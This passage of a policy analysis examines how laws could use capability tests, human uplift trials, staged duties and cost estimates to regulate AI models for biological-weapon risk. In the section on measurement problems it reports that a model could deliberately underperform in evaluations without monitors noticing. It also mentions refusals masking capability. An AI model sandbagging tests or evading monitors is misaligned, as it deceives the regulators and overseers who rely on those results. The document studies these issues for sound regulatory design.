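Part of the explanation is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with AI placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things.

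Some laboratory skill is also physical. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a technique is easier to copy after watching it. Participants may also have used the models badly, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so it isn't clear that more prompting would have helped.

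The trial deserves more weight than the benchmarks as evidence about novices using mid-2025 models. It is weaker evidence about late-2026 models, which are better at biology and have better tools. It also didn't test whether novices could obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so success in the trial would not mean that a novice could do the whole job alone.

METR reports that four new frontier models came out while the trial ran, and suggests running trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. Developers could then rely on benchmarks between trials. METR accepts that this works only when a developer can tighten safeguards after release. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it if the next trial shows that it is dangerous.

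Another objection is that novices are the wrong people to test. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, another forum post, argues that help for experts matters more and will arrive earlier. The September review finds it plausible that people with basic university training benefit more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists, so very little practical evidence supports the half of the draft clause that deals with them.

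### How a measurement goes wrong

Refusals can make a model score below its actual capability. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Counting refusals as wrong answers gives it a very low score, while leaving them out bases the score only on the questions it answered. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* mentions that some newer models rank below older ones from the same family because of refusals.

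Refusals hid capability most clearly when GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on the DNA-screening task. The version intended for launch refused the task, while the version without refusals set a new record, although SecureBio considered its method inconvenient for a real attacker. A regulator who tested only the launch version would have recorded no ability. Counting refusals can also mislead, because GPT-5.5 sometimes gave a refusal followed by a partly correct answer. The draft clause already requires testers to remove safeguards, but someone should also read a sample of the transcripts.

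Weak elicitation has the same effect and is harder to spot. If novices can halve a model's score by using it poorly, a careless tester can too, and a developer that wants to stay outside the law's scope has a reason to test poorly. A score that keeps rising as testers add time, tools or attempts is a warning sign. The rule could require testers to continue until extra effort stops raising the score, or let an outside evaluator repeat the test.

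Leaked questions inflate scores. A few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two public benchmarks posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early. The same pages can end up in a model's training data. If a model does much better on public questions than on similar unpublished ones, it has probably memorised some answers. An authority should keep its own questions secret and replace them regularly.

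Tests also become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk had quickly become saturated, meaning that leading models scored near the maximum. The virology test was an exception at the time. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on WMDP, the older set of questions about hazardous knowledge.

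Someone can also add capabilities to a model after it is tested. A clean result for an open-weight model means little unless the testers fine-tuned it as a plausible attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. For the startup, the useful comparison is between the original model and its modified version, using the same questions and tools.

The newest problem is that models may detect a test and behave differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, when told to underperform in evaluations, could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. The result doesn't show that the model would do this without being told to, but it weakens the usual check, which is to read the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. A sudden jump in score after brief training on harmless biology would also be suspicious, because so little training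 shouldn't teach a model much.

### Biological AI models

Most of these tests don't apply to the genome-model company's product, but a few come close to applying. ABLE measures how well a language model can operate biological AI models. In ReproBAIT, another SecureBio test, a language model has to rebuild a published biological tool from the paper describing it, and GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. Both tests score the language model but not the biological model. They also suggest that the company can't assume its users will be experts, because a novice might be able to operate the genome model through a chatbot.

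Tests of the biological models themselves are at an early stage. BioRiskEval, published in 2025, tests whether fine-tuning can restore abilities that developers tried to remove by filtering the training data. In some cases it could. The index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience relies on expert ratings. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists the abilities of leading biological models among the "hard cases" the organization still had to work on.

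The company could run a modest test of its own on harmless proteins or genes whose properties scientists have already measured, comparing its model's predictions with those of the best tool on the authority's dated list. If the model does no better, it probably gives trained biologists little they didn't already have. If it does much better, specialists would have to judge whether the advantage carries over to anything dangerous, since it might only help with medicine or crop research.

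Nobody has yet established what score on such a test corresponds to a serious hazard, so a pass mark set in law would be arbitrary. A rule could instead require expert assessment only for models trained on the genomes of viruses that infect people or animals.

### Decisions without proof

Even the richest developers have had trouble settling these questions. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The company had not determined that the model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out.

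In one trial of an AI model, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those using the model scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. Anthropic had treated a fivefold gain as the sign of significant risk. But the control group scored about 25%, so if the maximum was 100%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. A drafter who defines uplift as a multiple should check that the control group's score is low enough for that multiple to be possible.

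OpenAI made similar decisions in 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August as High in biology and chemistry under its own framework. It said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm but had chosen to be cautious. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company policies, has preserved this explanation.

Doubt remained after another year of testing. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter's account of the release, reports that the company also found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to develop weapons. OpenAI treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, including the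 cheapest. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and run larger human trials.

Anterola and colleagues could calculate a provisional common threshold for cyberattacks, but found the evidence on biology too thin to support one.

These decisions may be sensible precautions, since serious harm could come before proof. But if developers treat every strong model as hazardous, the category no longer distinguishes between them. A statute that required proof of danger would not have covered Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5, while one that covered any model whose developer couldn't rule out danger might apply to many of the small open-weight models the Shanghai laboratory tested. Anthropic and OpenAI had the resources to add safeguards in case they were needed, but the same uncertainty could keep the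 startup's product off the market.

### Which evidence could support a duty

A model's score on a question-based test can justify a duty to investigate further or to report the result. For a test the size of the virology one, the statute should allow a margin of about five points on either side of the cut-off. It should not impose costly safeguards or penalties based on the score alone, because the wet-laboratory trial showed that a high-scoring model may give a novice little practical help.

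Tests with tools can support a narrower duty. If a model repeatedly gets DNA designs past screening software, and an independent evaluator gets the same result, an authority has good reason to require safeguards against that use without deciding whether the model helps with a whole weapon. Red-teaming can justify an inquiry, and perhaps a temporary designation if two separate teams reach the same conclusion.

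Controlled trials are the best basis for the heaviest duties, but the law has to specify which end of the margin of error determines whether a duty applies. Suppose the draft clause set the published amount at an increase of five percentage points. The margin of error in the wet-laboratory trial ran from a ten-point decrease to a seven-point increase. A duty that applied unless the developer had ruled out a five-point increase would have covered the models of mid-2025, but a duty that applied only once somebody had demonstrated a five-point increase would not have.

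The large laboratory can pay for a bigger trial, so requiring it to rule out the increase is reasonable. The startup and the genome-model company cannot, so in their cases the authority should have to produce evidence that the increase is more likely than not. A 15-point threshold would avoid much of this difficulty, since the existing trial was large enough to rule out an increase that large, but it would not cover a model that tripled novices' chance of success from a baseline of 6.6%.

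## Arranging tests and duties in stages

Under a capability trigger, somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the duties apply, whatever evidence the law requires. If only developers of hazardous models have to test, a developer can't tell whether it has that duty until it has tested. A compute threshold avoids this circularity because a developer can calculate a model's FLOP count without testing the model.

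A drafter who wants a capability-based trigger can deal with the problem in four ways. The law can require testing by every developer, or only by those that a simple filter selects. It can also have a public body test models after release, or presume that certain models are hazardous until their developers show otherwise.

Requiring every developer to test would miss the fewest hazardous models, but even a company whose model reads invoices would have to prove that the model can't help with a virus. Public testing after release would spare developers that work, but it can come too late. SecureBio describes a 2026 case in which officials began to fear that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model after its public release. The US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide.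 The department has since lifted its restrictions. Anthropic could withdraw Fable because it controlled access to the model, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

That leaves filters and presumptions, which a law can combine.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that the burden of a requirement should match the quality of the evidence behind it. Training compute is a crude sign of risk, so on its own it should lead only to inexpensive and reversible requirements, such as notifying a regulator and evaluating the model. Capability evaluations are a better sign of risk, so their results should determine which safeguards a developer needs.

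Their rough ranking of possible metrics explains the order. Compute scores "medium" for its correlation with risk but "high" for ease of measurement and difficulty of circumvention. Capability evaluations score "medium to high" for correlation with risk but only "low to medium" for difficulty of circumvention, since a developer can choose convenient tests or train its model to do badly on them. Regulators in other fields also start with the simpler measurement. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before carrying out a thorough ecological risk assessment.

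Heim and Koessler would allow a few precautions at the compute stage, such as securing the model's weights, as long as the developer can relax them if the evaluations show little risk.

The Institute for Law & AI gives similar advice. In comments to California's working group on frontier AI, two of its staff recommended pairing compute thresholds with capability thresholds (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, also from the institute, describes two ways to do this. A law can require evaluations only for models above the compute threshold, or it can also use evaluations as a separate way to cover models below it. Only the second could cover the fine-tuning startup or the genome-model company.

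Compute is an especially poor filter for biological AI models. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, compares two well-known models. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, took 1.38×10^23 FLOP to train, just above the threshold in the revoked executive order. RFdiffusion, which designs proteins that don't exist in nature, took 2.14×10^20 FLOP, less than 1/400 of the threshold. Rivera considers protein design potentially more hazardous than structure prediction.

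Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because one low enough to include RFdiffusion would also include a great many student projects. At the chip prices and speeds used earlier, RFdiffusion's training compute would cost about $300. Heim and Koessler have doubts about biological compute thresholds for much the same reason. They note that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, and that data quality matters much more to what those tools can do.

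### Filters that suit biology

A filter based on training data would select models trained on the genomes of viruses that infect people or animals, or on data linking such genomes to the severity of disease. A developer knows before training begins whether it will use such data. If the genome-model company used only crop genomes, it could record that fact and do nothing more.

The question has to apply to anyone who trains the model further. Evo's developers left the genomes of animal viruses out of its training data, but Rivera reports that others fine-tuned the model on such genomes shortly after its release. A filter based on training data would also miss a tool like RFdiffusion if its danger came from a general ability to design proteins. A short list of abilities that require review regardless of training data would help, though someone would have to keep it current.

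Rivera doesn't favour removing hazardous data as a main safeguard, partly because vaccine researchers need the same data. Using the data question as a filter is less drastic, because a developer who answers yes can still use the data but has to run a test.

For general language models, the data question is nearly useless, since the huge collections of web text they train on almost always include some virology. A score on an inexpensive screening test would work better. SecureBio already combines a model's results on several biological benchmarks into one number, the Bio Capabilities Index. For a legal screening test, developers would have to run their models without safeguards and use the same settings, or the scores wouldn't be comparable.

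If the startup's fine-tuning hadn't raised the model's score, the startup would have no further duties, and any remaining duties would fall on the original developer.

European guidance filters modified models by compute instead. The limit is normally a third of the original model's training compute, but according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that can't know or estimate that compute uses a fixed figure. For an original model without systemic risk, the figure is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or 3.3×10^22. The startup added 10^23. If it knows that the original took 8×10^24, it is far below the limit, but if it can't know or estimate this, it is three times over the fixed figure. Going over would bring only the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, but whether the startup had those duties would depend on whether another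 company had published its training compute. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 avoided this dependence by requiring the original developer to give fine-tuners the information they needed to work out their position.

Rivera suggests that US science funders review university projects expected to produce a model with worrying abilities before awarding the money. This avoids the circularity by asking researchers to predict the model's abilities, but it doesn't cover companies that train models without public grants.

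### How far one test can be trusted

Filters are worth using because hazardous models are probably rare, and even a good test for something rare gives mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 models are hazardous, and a test catches 90% of the hazardous models and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would correctly flag 9 models and wrongly flag about 50.

flagged = (0.90 × 10) + (0.05 × 990) = 9 + 49.5, or about 58

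share of flagged models that are hazardous = 9 ÷ 58.5 ≈ 15%

The test wrongly flags only one harmless model in 20, but there are 99 times as many harmless models as hazardous ones. Suppose the flagged models then take a second, equally accurate test whose errors are unrelated to the first test's.

| Stage | Hazardous models | Harmless models | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 10 | 990 | 1% |
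| Flagged once | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Flagged twice | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |

About 11 models remain, and roughly three quarters of them are hazardous, but the two tests together miss nearly two of the original ten hazardous models.

The result depends heavily on the tests being independent. If half of the false alarms came from a weakness that both tests shared, such as rewarding textbook knowledge, those 25 or so harmless models would be flagged again. About 34 models would then remain, and only 24% of them would be hazardous. A second set of exam questions is therefore a bad way to confirm the first. A trial with people, or a task that requires the model to use real software, is more likely to produce different errors.

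An inexpensive filter before the first test has a similar effect. If the filter removed 90% of the harmless models and one of the ten hazardous ones, testing the rest once would flag about 13 models, 62% of them hazardous. However, the hazardous model that the filter removed would go untested.

### Presumptions that a test can lift

SB 1047 originally presumed that models above its threshold might be dangerous and let developers show otherwise. In the first version of this exemption, recorded in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* and called a "positive safety determination", a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. By June 2024 this had become the "limited duty exemption", for which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required only "reasonable assurance", a term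 the bill said did not mean full or practical certainty.

A developer could claim the exemption before training a model if the model would be no more capable in general than one that was already exempt, or than one the bill didn't cover that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. One company's testing could therefore qualify all later, weaker models for the exemption. Otherwise, the developer could train the model under precautions, test it afterwards, and claim the exemption if the results were good enough. In either case, it had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury.

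Under the bill, a developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith before training stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other requirements. This protection did not apply if the developer ignored a foreseeable weakness in its tests, including any that a comparable developer or a recognised standards body had identified by the time of release.

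The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exemption put developers in a "perpetual catch-22", because they couldn't train a model until they had shown it was safe and couldn't show it was safe until they had trained it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) quotes the complaint and agrees that the exemption depended on developers assessing a model that didn't exist yet. The committee then removed the exemption.

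The complaint was overstated. The June text let a developer train a model without an exemption if it secured the model, could shut it down and had a written safety protocol, provided that no unreasonable risk of serious harm remained. The committee also reasoned that exempting some models above a certain size made little sense, since the bill assumed that models of that size were risky. But if compute is only a filter, the later stages exist to free models from duties when tests show they are harmless. Zvi thought the exemption had handled false positives very well. Without it, the developer of a covered model that tests had shown to be harmless would have kept the same basic duties as developers of other covered models, although by then the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

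A law on biological misuse could revive the exemption with two changes. The comparison with exempt models should use biological tests instead of general capability, and the developer should have to certify its results before release. The June text let a developer file its certification up to 30 days after public release, which is too late for an open-weight model.

The EU's presumption of systemic risk still exists. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the systemic-risk condition, or of learning that it will. With the notice, the developer can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) confirms that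 the developer bears the burden of proof.

Orrick adds that the notice may fall due before training ends. The developer would then have to argue about an unfinished model, a milder form of the Californian problem, though it could cite forecasts and early test results. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

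The European category covers several kinds of danger, so a developer that proved its model useless for biology might still have to address the risk of cyberattacks. A biological rule could allow a narrower rebuttal that lifts only the biological duties.

Arnold and Bernardo list other choices in designing an exemption, including who decides, how long it lasts and whether it takes effect automatically. One of their examples would exempt a model that had not contributed to a particular risk after months of use. This is a poor test of biological weapons risk, because attacks are so rare that a few months without one would be likely even if a dangerous model were in use.

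### Matching duties to evidence

A staged law can attach heavier duties to each step as the evidence improves. The table gives one possible arrangement.

| Evidence | Duties | How they end |
|---|---|---|
| The filter picks out the model | Run the screening test and keep the results | The score is clearly below the cut-off |
| The screening score is high | Notify the authority, cooperate with a second test and delay any open-weight release | The second test finds no serious hazard, or the authority misses its deadline |
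| The second test confirms the hazard | Test more fully, add safeguards, control access and protect the weights | New evidence persuades the authority that the hazard is absent |

In the example with 1,000 models, the second row would apply to between five and six harmless models for every hazardous one. It is reasonable to require notice for all of them, but not expensive safeguards. The third row would apply to about three hazardous models for every harmless one, so heavier duties are easier to justify.

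Controlled access is a particularly heavy duty for small developers. Users usually send requests to the developer's server instead of running the model themselves. Rivera points out that most academic groups couldn't afford the servers or the staff, and aren't equipped to decide which users to trust. Access through a server also makes it harder for other scientists to check a model or adapt it to their own work. Rivera concludes that controlled access isn't appropriate for current biological tools, but could become appropriate for more capable ones. If a second test confirmed a serious hazard, the US national laboratories could host the model, as Rivera proposes, so that a university wouldn't have to build its own system.

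Duties that depend on test results can also discourage testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that developers would have a reason not to investigate their models or disclose what they found. The risk is greatest when testing is voluntary, because a developer can avoid the duties by not testing. In the arrangement above, the filter makes the screening test compulsory, but a developer could still carry it out half-heartedly. SecureBio proposes a safe harbour that would protect developers from liability if they submit their models to independent testing and address the risks it finds.

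### Warning levels and if-then rules

The last row of the table still depends on somebody deciding that a model is hazardous, and that decision tends to come late. Testers can't show that a model can help make a new weapon without evidence about nearly the whole process, and they can't ethically carry out that process. A company can deny that the model has this ability by pointing to one step where it falls short. Anthropic chose to add protections against novel weapons to Mythos 5 despite judging it below the threshold, but a company under more commercial pressure might not have done so.

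Intermediate warning levels would allow some of these decisions to be made earlier. Each level would depend on something testers can measure, such as how long novices take to finish a harmless laboratory task with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct the model's plans. Reaching a level would trigger a specified response, such as a larger trial or tighter limits on access for unverified users.

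These levels would cause more false alarms. A level based on time might well have applied to the models in the wet-laboratory trial, which helped people grow cells sooner but made no significant difference to the main outcome. That false alarm would have been acceptable if it led to another trial, but not if it led to a ban on release.

An if-then rule starts even earlier, before anyone has built the model. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) describes a recommendation from the US National Academies that the Defense Department and the government's AI Safety Institute watch for particular datasets and abilities. For instance, if researchers clearly link viruses' genetic sequences to the severity of disease, the government should evaluate whether AI models can predict or design severity. If a model can predictably generate a new virus able to copy itself, the government should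 assess the risk of weapons.

The reasoning is that a biological model needs good data, so the data provide an early warning. The government monitors the data, and developers have no duties until there is something specific to look for. But a company or a state can collect data privately, and the Academies' version leads to monitoring rather than legal obligations. A legislature could go further and require any model trained on a listed dataset to take the screening test.

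Such rules also need frequent revision. According to the post, designing new self-replicating pathogens was still far beyond the AI models the Academies considered. In the same year, researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to design a bacterial virus that was harmless to people but was a step towards meeting the second condition.

### Why open-weight models have to finish the tests first

A company that hosts its own model can release it to a few users, continue testing, and restrict it if the results are bad. Developers lose this option once they publish a model's weights, and Rivera notes that nobody can then effectively monitor the model's use.

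Developers could offer a hosted model to verified users after the screening test, while the second test continued, but they should complete both tests before publishing the weights of an open-weight model. The delay would fall heavily on academics, who usually publish their models so that others can check and improve them. A firm deadline for the authority would limit the delay. If it had not decided within, say, 60 days of receiving the screening result, the developer could publish.

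Arnold and Bernardo favour a more permissive rule. They suggest that a law might generally exempt open models and restrict them only once an authority has evidence that they materially increase a particular risk, that milder measures wouldn't be enough, and that the restriction is narrow. This burden of proof is sensible given their judgement that current open systems do more good than harm. But the authority can meet it in time only if it sees the model before publication, so a general exemption would have to leave the filter and the screening test in place.

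### Company-size floors

Basing the trigger on the company instead of the model also avoids the circularity. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, propose that duties apply to any developer that spends a large amount on AI research and development, and their sample wording sets the threshold at $1 billion in the previous or current calendar year. A company knows its budget without testing a model, and the group of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do.

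They also argue that some dangers don't come from a single model. A developer might have a very capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model with it. Separate tests could clear both, although the two together might pose a serious risk. Duties on the company would cover the combination, along with poor security and dishonest employees. Regular company disclosures would also avoid arguments about whether an updated model counts as a new one.

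A large company might try to divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such tricks would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

For biological misuse, the problem with the floor is the companies it leaves out. The startup's yearly budget is a two-hundredth of the proposed figure, and the genome-model company's is smaller still. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large companies might not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and they say they have no very good answer for the other companies. They suggest a separate company-based regime if only a manageable number of firms build such models, but doubt that this would last. They also want heavy investment in defences. In a footnote, they allow that a trigger based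 on clearly demonstrated dangerous capabilities might be reasonable if legislators drafted it cautiously.

A size floor is therefore a good basis for standing duties such as yearly audits and staff checks, but a bad one for deciding who runs a screening test. A 12-person company couldn't manage those standing duties, and they make most sense where many powerful models are in one place. Company size could also determine how much of the later work a developer does itself. Arnold and Bernardo suggest requiring smaller companies to report without making them run the same evaluations as large ones. The large laboratory would then arrange its own second test under the authority's supervision, while the startup and the genome-model company would report a high screening score and hand over the model for the authority to test.

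## Working out what testing would cost a startup

Whether the fine-tuning startup and the genome-model company could run even a screening test themselves depends on the price. Few developers or testers publish prices, so the estimates below combine the available figures with assumptions about working time. Both companies spend $250,000 a year per employee, or about $5,000 a week. That includes rent and computing, so it slightly overstates the cost of a week's work.

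### A price list

Question tests cost little to run. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* gives the price of running one suite of general tests on a model: $81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $109 for GPT-4o and $345 for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025. A much larger suite in 2022 cost between $85 and $10,926 per model, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's site.

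Nobody seems to have published a price for the biological tests, but their design gives an upper limit on the price. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company tested Beam, its first open-weight model, before release in November. Beam answered 503 questions from four of SecureBio's tests, three times each, using at most 65,536 tokens per answer.

503 × 3 × 65,536 ≈ 99 million tokens

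At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output price of $15 per million tokens, that comes to about $1,500. Most answers would stop well short of the limit. The cost of testing may not fall much as AI gets cheaper, because *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or risen, partly because models had grown larger.

Tests in which the model uses tools cost more. Reflection gave Beam two DNA-design tasks with ten sequences each, and allowed three attempts per sequence and up to two and a half hours per attempt. That is at most 150 hours, or $2,400 on a server with eight H100 chips at $2 per chip per hour. The Hugging Face article reports a similar maximum of $2,829 for a single run of published agent benchmarks, and warns that a credible test may need eight runs because agents' results vary so much.

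Access to restricted test sets has no published price either. In February 2026, METR estimated that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $400,000 to build and that LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. If 20 to 100 developers split the cost of a test like the Virology Capabilities Test, each would pay $4,000 to $20,000. The calculations below assume that access costs $10,000 a year.

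The nearest thing to a published rate for expert red-teaming comes from *ABC-Bench*. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) paid biologists with PhDs or similar experience $200 for each task of up to five hours, or about $40 an hour, to see how well people did on the tests they had written for AI agents. Specialists who can judge a dangerous answer, and whom a developer would trust with an unreleased model, would surely charge more. SecureBio's scientists needed about 22 hours to question GPT-5.5, but somebody also has to prepare the questions and write up the results. If we assume 100 to 300 hours at $100 to $300 an hour, red-teaming would cost $10,000 to $90,000, and $40,000 is a reasonable middle figure.

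The price of a human trial depends mainly on whether it takes place in a laboratory. According to METR, the 153-person wet-laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. Most of the costs were fixed, so a smaller trial would not be proportionately cheaper. If 60% was fixed, an 80-person trial, about enough to detect an increase of 20 percentage points, would still cost $1.5 million. A 500-person trial, enough to detect a doubling from a low starting point, would cost $3.6 million.

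Cheaper trials exist, but they provide much weaker evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, some with AI and some without. The differences between the two groups were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with ten people.

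Reflection's trial had 20 participants without science degrees, who each spent five hours writing a plan for a hazardous laboratory project that nobody carried out. At $40 an hour, their time would have cost $4,000. Outside specialists designed and applied the marking scheme, so the whole exercise might cost $25,000 to $50,000. Half the participants used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but no group worked without AI, so the trial could not measure how much more the models helped than other resources would have.

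An outside audit would examine the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for developers at or near the frontier, covering security and decision-making as well as tests, but its summary doesn't include a price. Two auditors working for four weeks at $200 an hour would cost $64,000, and four working for eight weeks at $400 would cost about $510,000. Even the lower figure would be a lot for a company with one model and 12 employees.

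The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act doesn't include the cost of testing for dangerous capabilities, because legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later. Its figures cover high-risk uses such as recruitment software. The Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

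The table brings the assumptions together. Staff time includes keeping records, for which there is no published figure.

| Item | Range | Figure used | When it recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the tests | 1 to 4 weeks | $10,000 | Once, then occasional repairs |
| Access to restricted questions | $4,000 to $20,000 | $10,000 | Yearly |
| Running the questions | $100 to $7,500 | $1,500 | Every release |
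| Staff time and documentation | 1 to 4 weeks | $10,000 | Every release |
| Expert red-teaming | $10,000 to $90,000 | $40,000 | Every release |
| Wet-laboratory trial | $1.5 million to $3.6 million | $1.9 million | Every major advance |
| Outside audit | $64,000 to $510,000 | Not included below | Perhaps yearly |

### What the two companies would pay

On these figures, screening costs the startup $31,500 for its first release and $11,500 for each later one. The genome-model company can't use the question sets, so it saves the $10,000 for access, but it would probably need two more weeks to build a comparison with existing biological tools. Its bill is therefore about the same.

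Training costs vary far more than testing costs. At the chip prices used earlier, the startup's fine-tuning cost $140,000, the genome model $28,000, and the large laboratory's model about $420 million. The last figure is plausible, since Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to put the most expensive training runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

The next table gives the cost of a first release as a share of the yearly budget and as a share of the training cost. For the large laboratory, it uses yearly revenue instead of the budget.

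| Regime | Cost | Startup | Genome-model company | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | $31,500 | 0.6%; 23% | 1.1%; 113% | 0.0006%; 0.008% |
| Screening and red-teaming | $71,500 | 1.4%; 51% | 2.4%; 255% | 0.001%; 0.02% |
| Both, plus a wet-laboratory trial | $1.97 million | 39%; 14 times | 66%; 70 times | 0.04%; 0.5% |

The genome-model company would spend more on screening its model than on training it, but nearly all its money goes on staff and data, so the training bill is a poor measure of what it can afford. Screening would be a minor expense relative to either company's budget, while a laboratory trial would be ruinous. The trial would also occupy four people for a year, a fifth of the startup's staff and a third of the genome-model company's. The 66% figure is probably too low, because testing a genome model properly would require trained biologists, who are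 harder to recruit than students.

Frequent releases could make even the cheaper regimes unaffordable. The yearly cost of n releases is:

screening only: $20,000 + n × $11,500

screening and red-teaming: $20,000 + n × $51,500

Suppose a company can spend 5% of its budget on testing, an arbitrary limit. The startup could afford 20 screened releases a year, but only four if each also needed red-teaming. The genome-model company could afford 11 screened releases, or two with red-teaming. If red-teaming cost $90,000, the top of its range, the startup could afford two releases and the genome-model company one. A startup that updated its model every week and had to screen 50 versions would spend $595,000, or 12% of its budget. A drafter can avoid most of this cost by requiring a new test only after substantial further training, or after any training on hazardous biological data.

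Waiting for the authority's decision may cost a company more than testing. Over the 60-day limit suggested earlier, the startup would spend about $820,000 on salaries and other expenses, and the genome-model company about $490,000. Not all of that would be wasted, since the staff have other work, but a company that needs the new model's revenue could run out of money while its $40,000 test is in the queue.

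### Do testing costs favour large firms?

Organisations representing small developers mostly argue from principle and give no testing costs. The App Association's *Comments of ACT* (2025), sent to California's working group on frontier AI, asks for oversight scaled to the risk of each use instead of one set of rules for everybody. The association represents small software companies, though much of its funding has come from Apple. The association also wants regulators to accept documentation from a model's original developer, because a company that builds on another's model may not have access to the training data.

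The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open-source AI, including biomedical models, sent comments to the same working group. Its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* warns that making developers "micromanage" how others use their models would stifle innovation. The coalition's members would gain from lighter duties on open models. The venture capitalist David Sacks has argued that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that would hurt smaller rivals.

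The arithmetic supports them on the most expensive tests. The large laboratory's revenue is a thousand times the startup's budget, so the same bill would take up a thousand times as large a share of the startup's money. Large companies also already have evaluation teams. METR considers finding skilled people, especially those who can organise a trial, a bigger obstacle than money, and a startup would have to compete with the laboratories to hire them.

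Large developers do spend more in total. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that evaluating AI capabilities thoroughly costs millions of dollars a year, while the price of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. The first developer to reach a hazardous capability will therefore usually be one that can afford to investigate it. Small companies that match it later are less able to pay, but someone else may already have done the most expensive work.

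American law on children's products shows that a testing rule can be worth keeping even when small firms' complaints about its cost are justified. In 2008, Congress required outside laboratories to test these products for hazards such as lead. Small toymakers protested that a test cost the same for a batch of 50 toys as for 50,000. In 2011, Congress relaxed the testing for makers with no more than $1 million in yearly revenue from consumer products and no more than 7,500 units of the product being tested. They still had to meet the same safety limits and pay for outside tests for some of the most serious hazards, including lead paint. The exemption made sense partly because a small batch of toys can poison only a few children. A genome model with a dozen users is less reassuring, because a single user might be able to harm many people with it.

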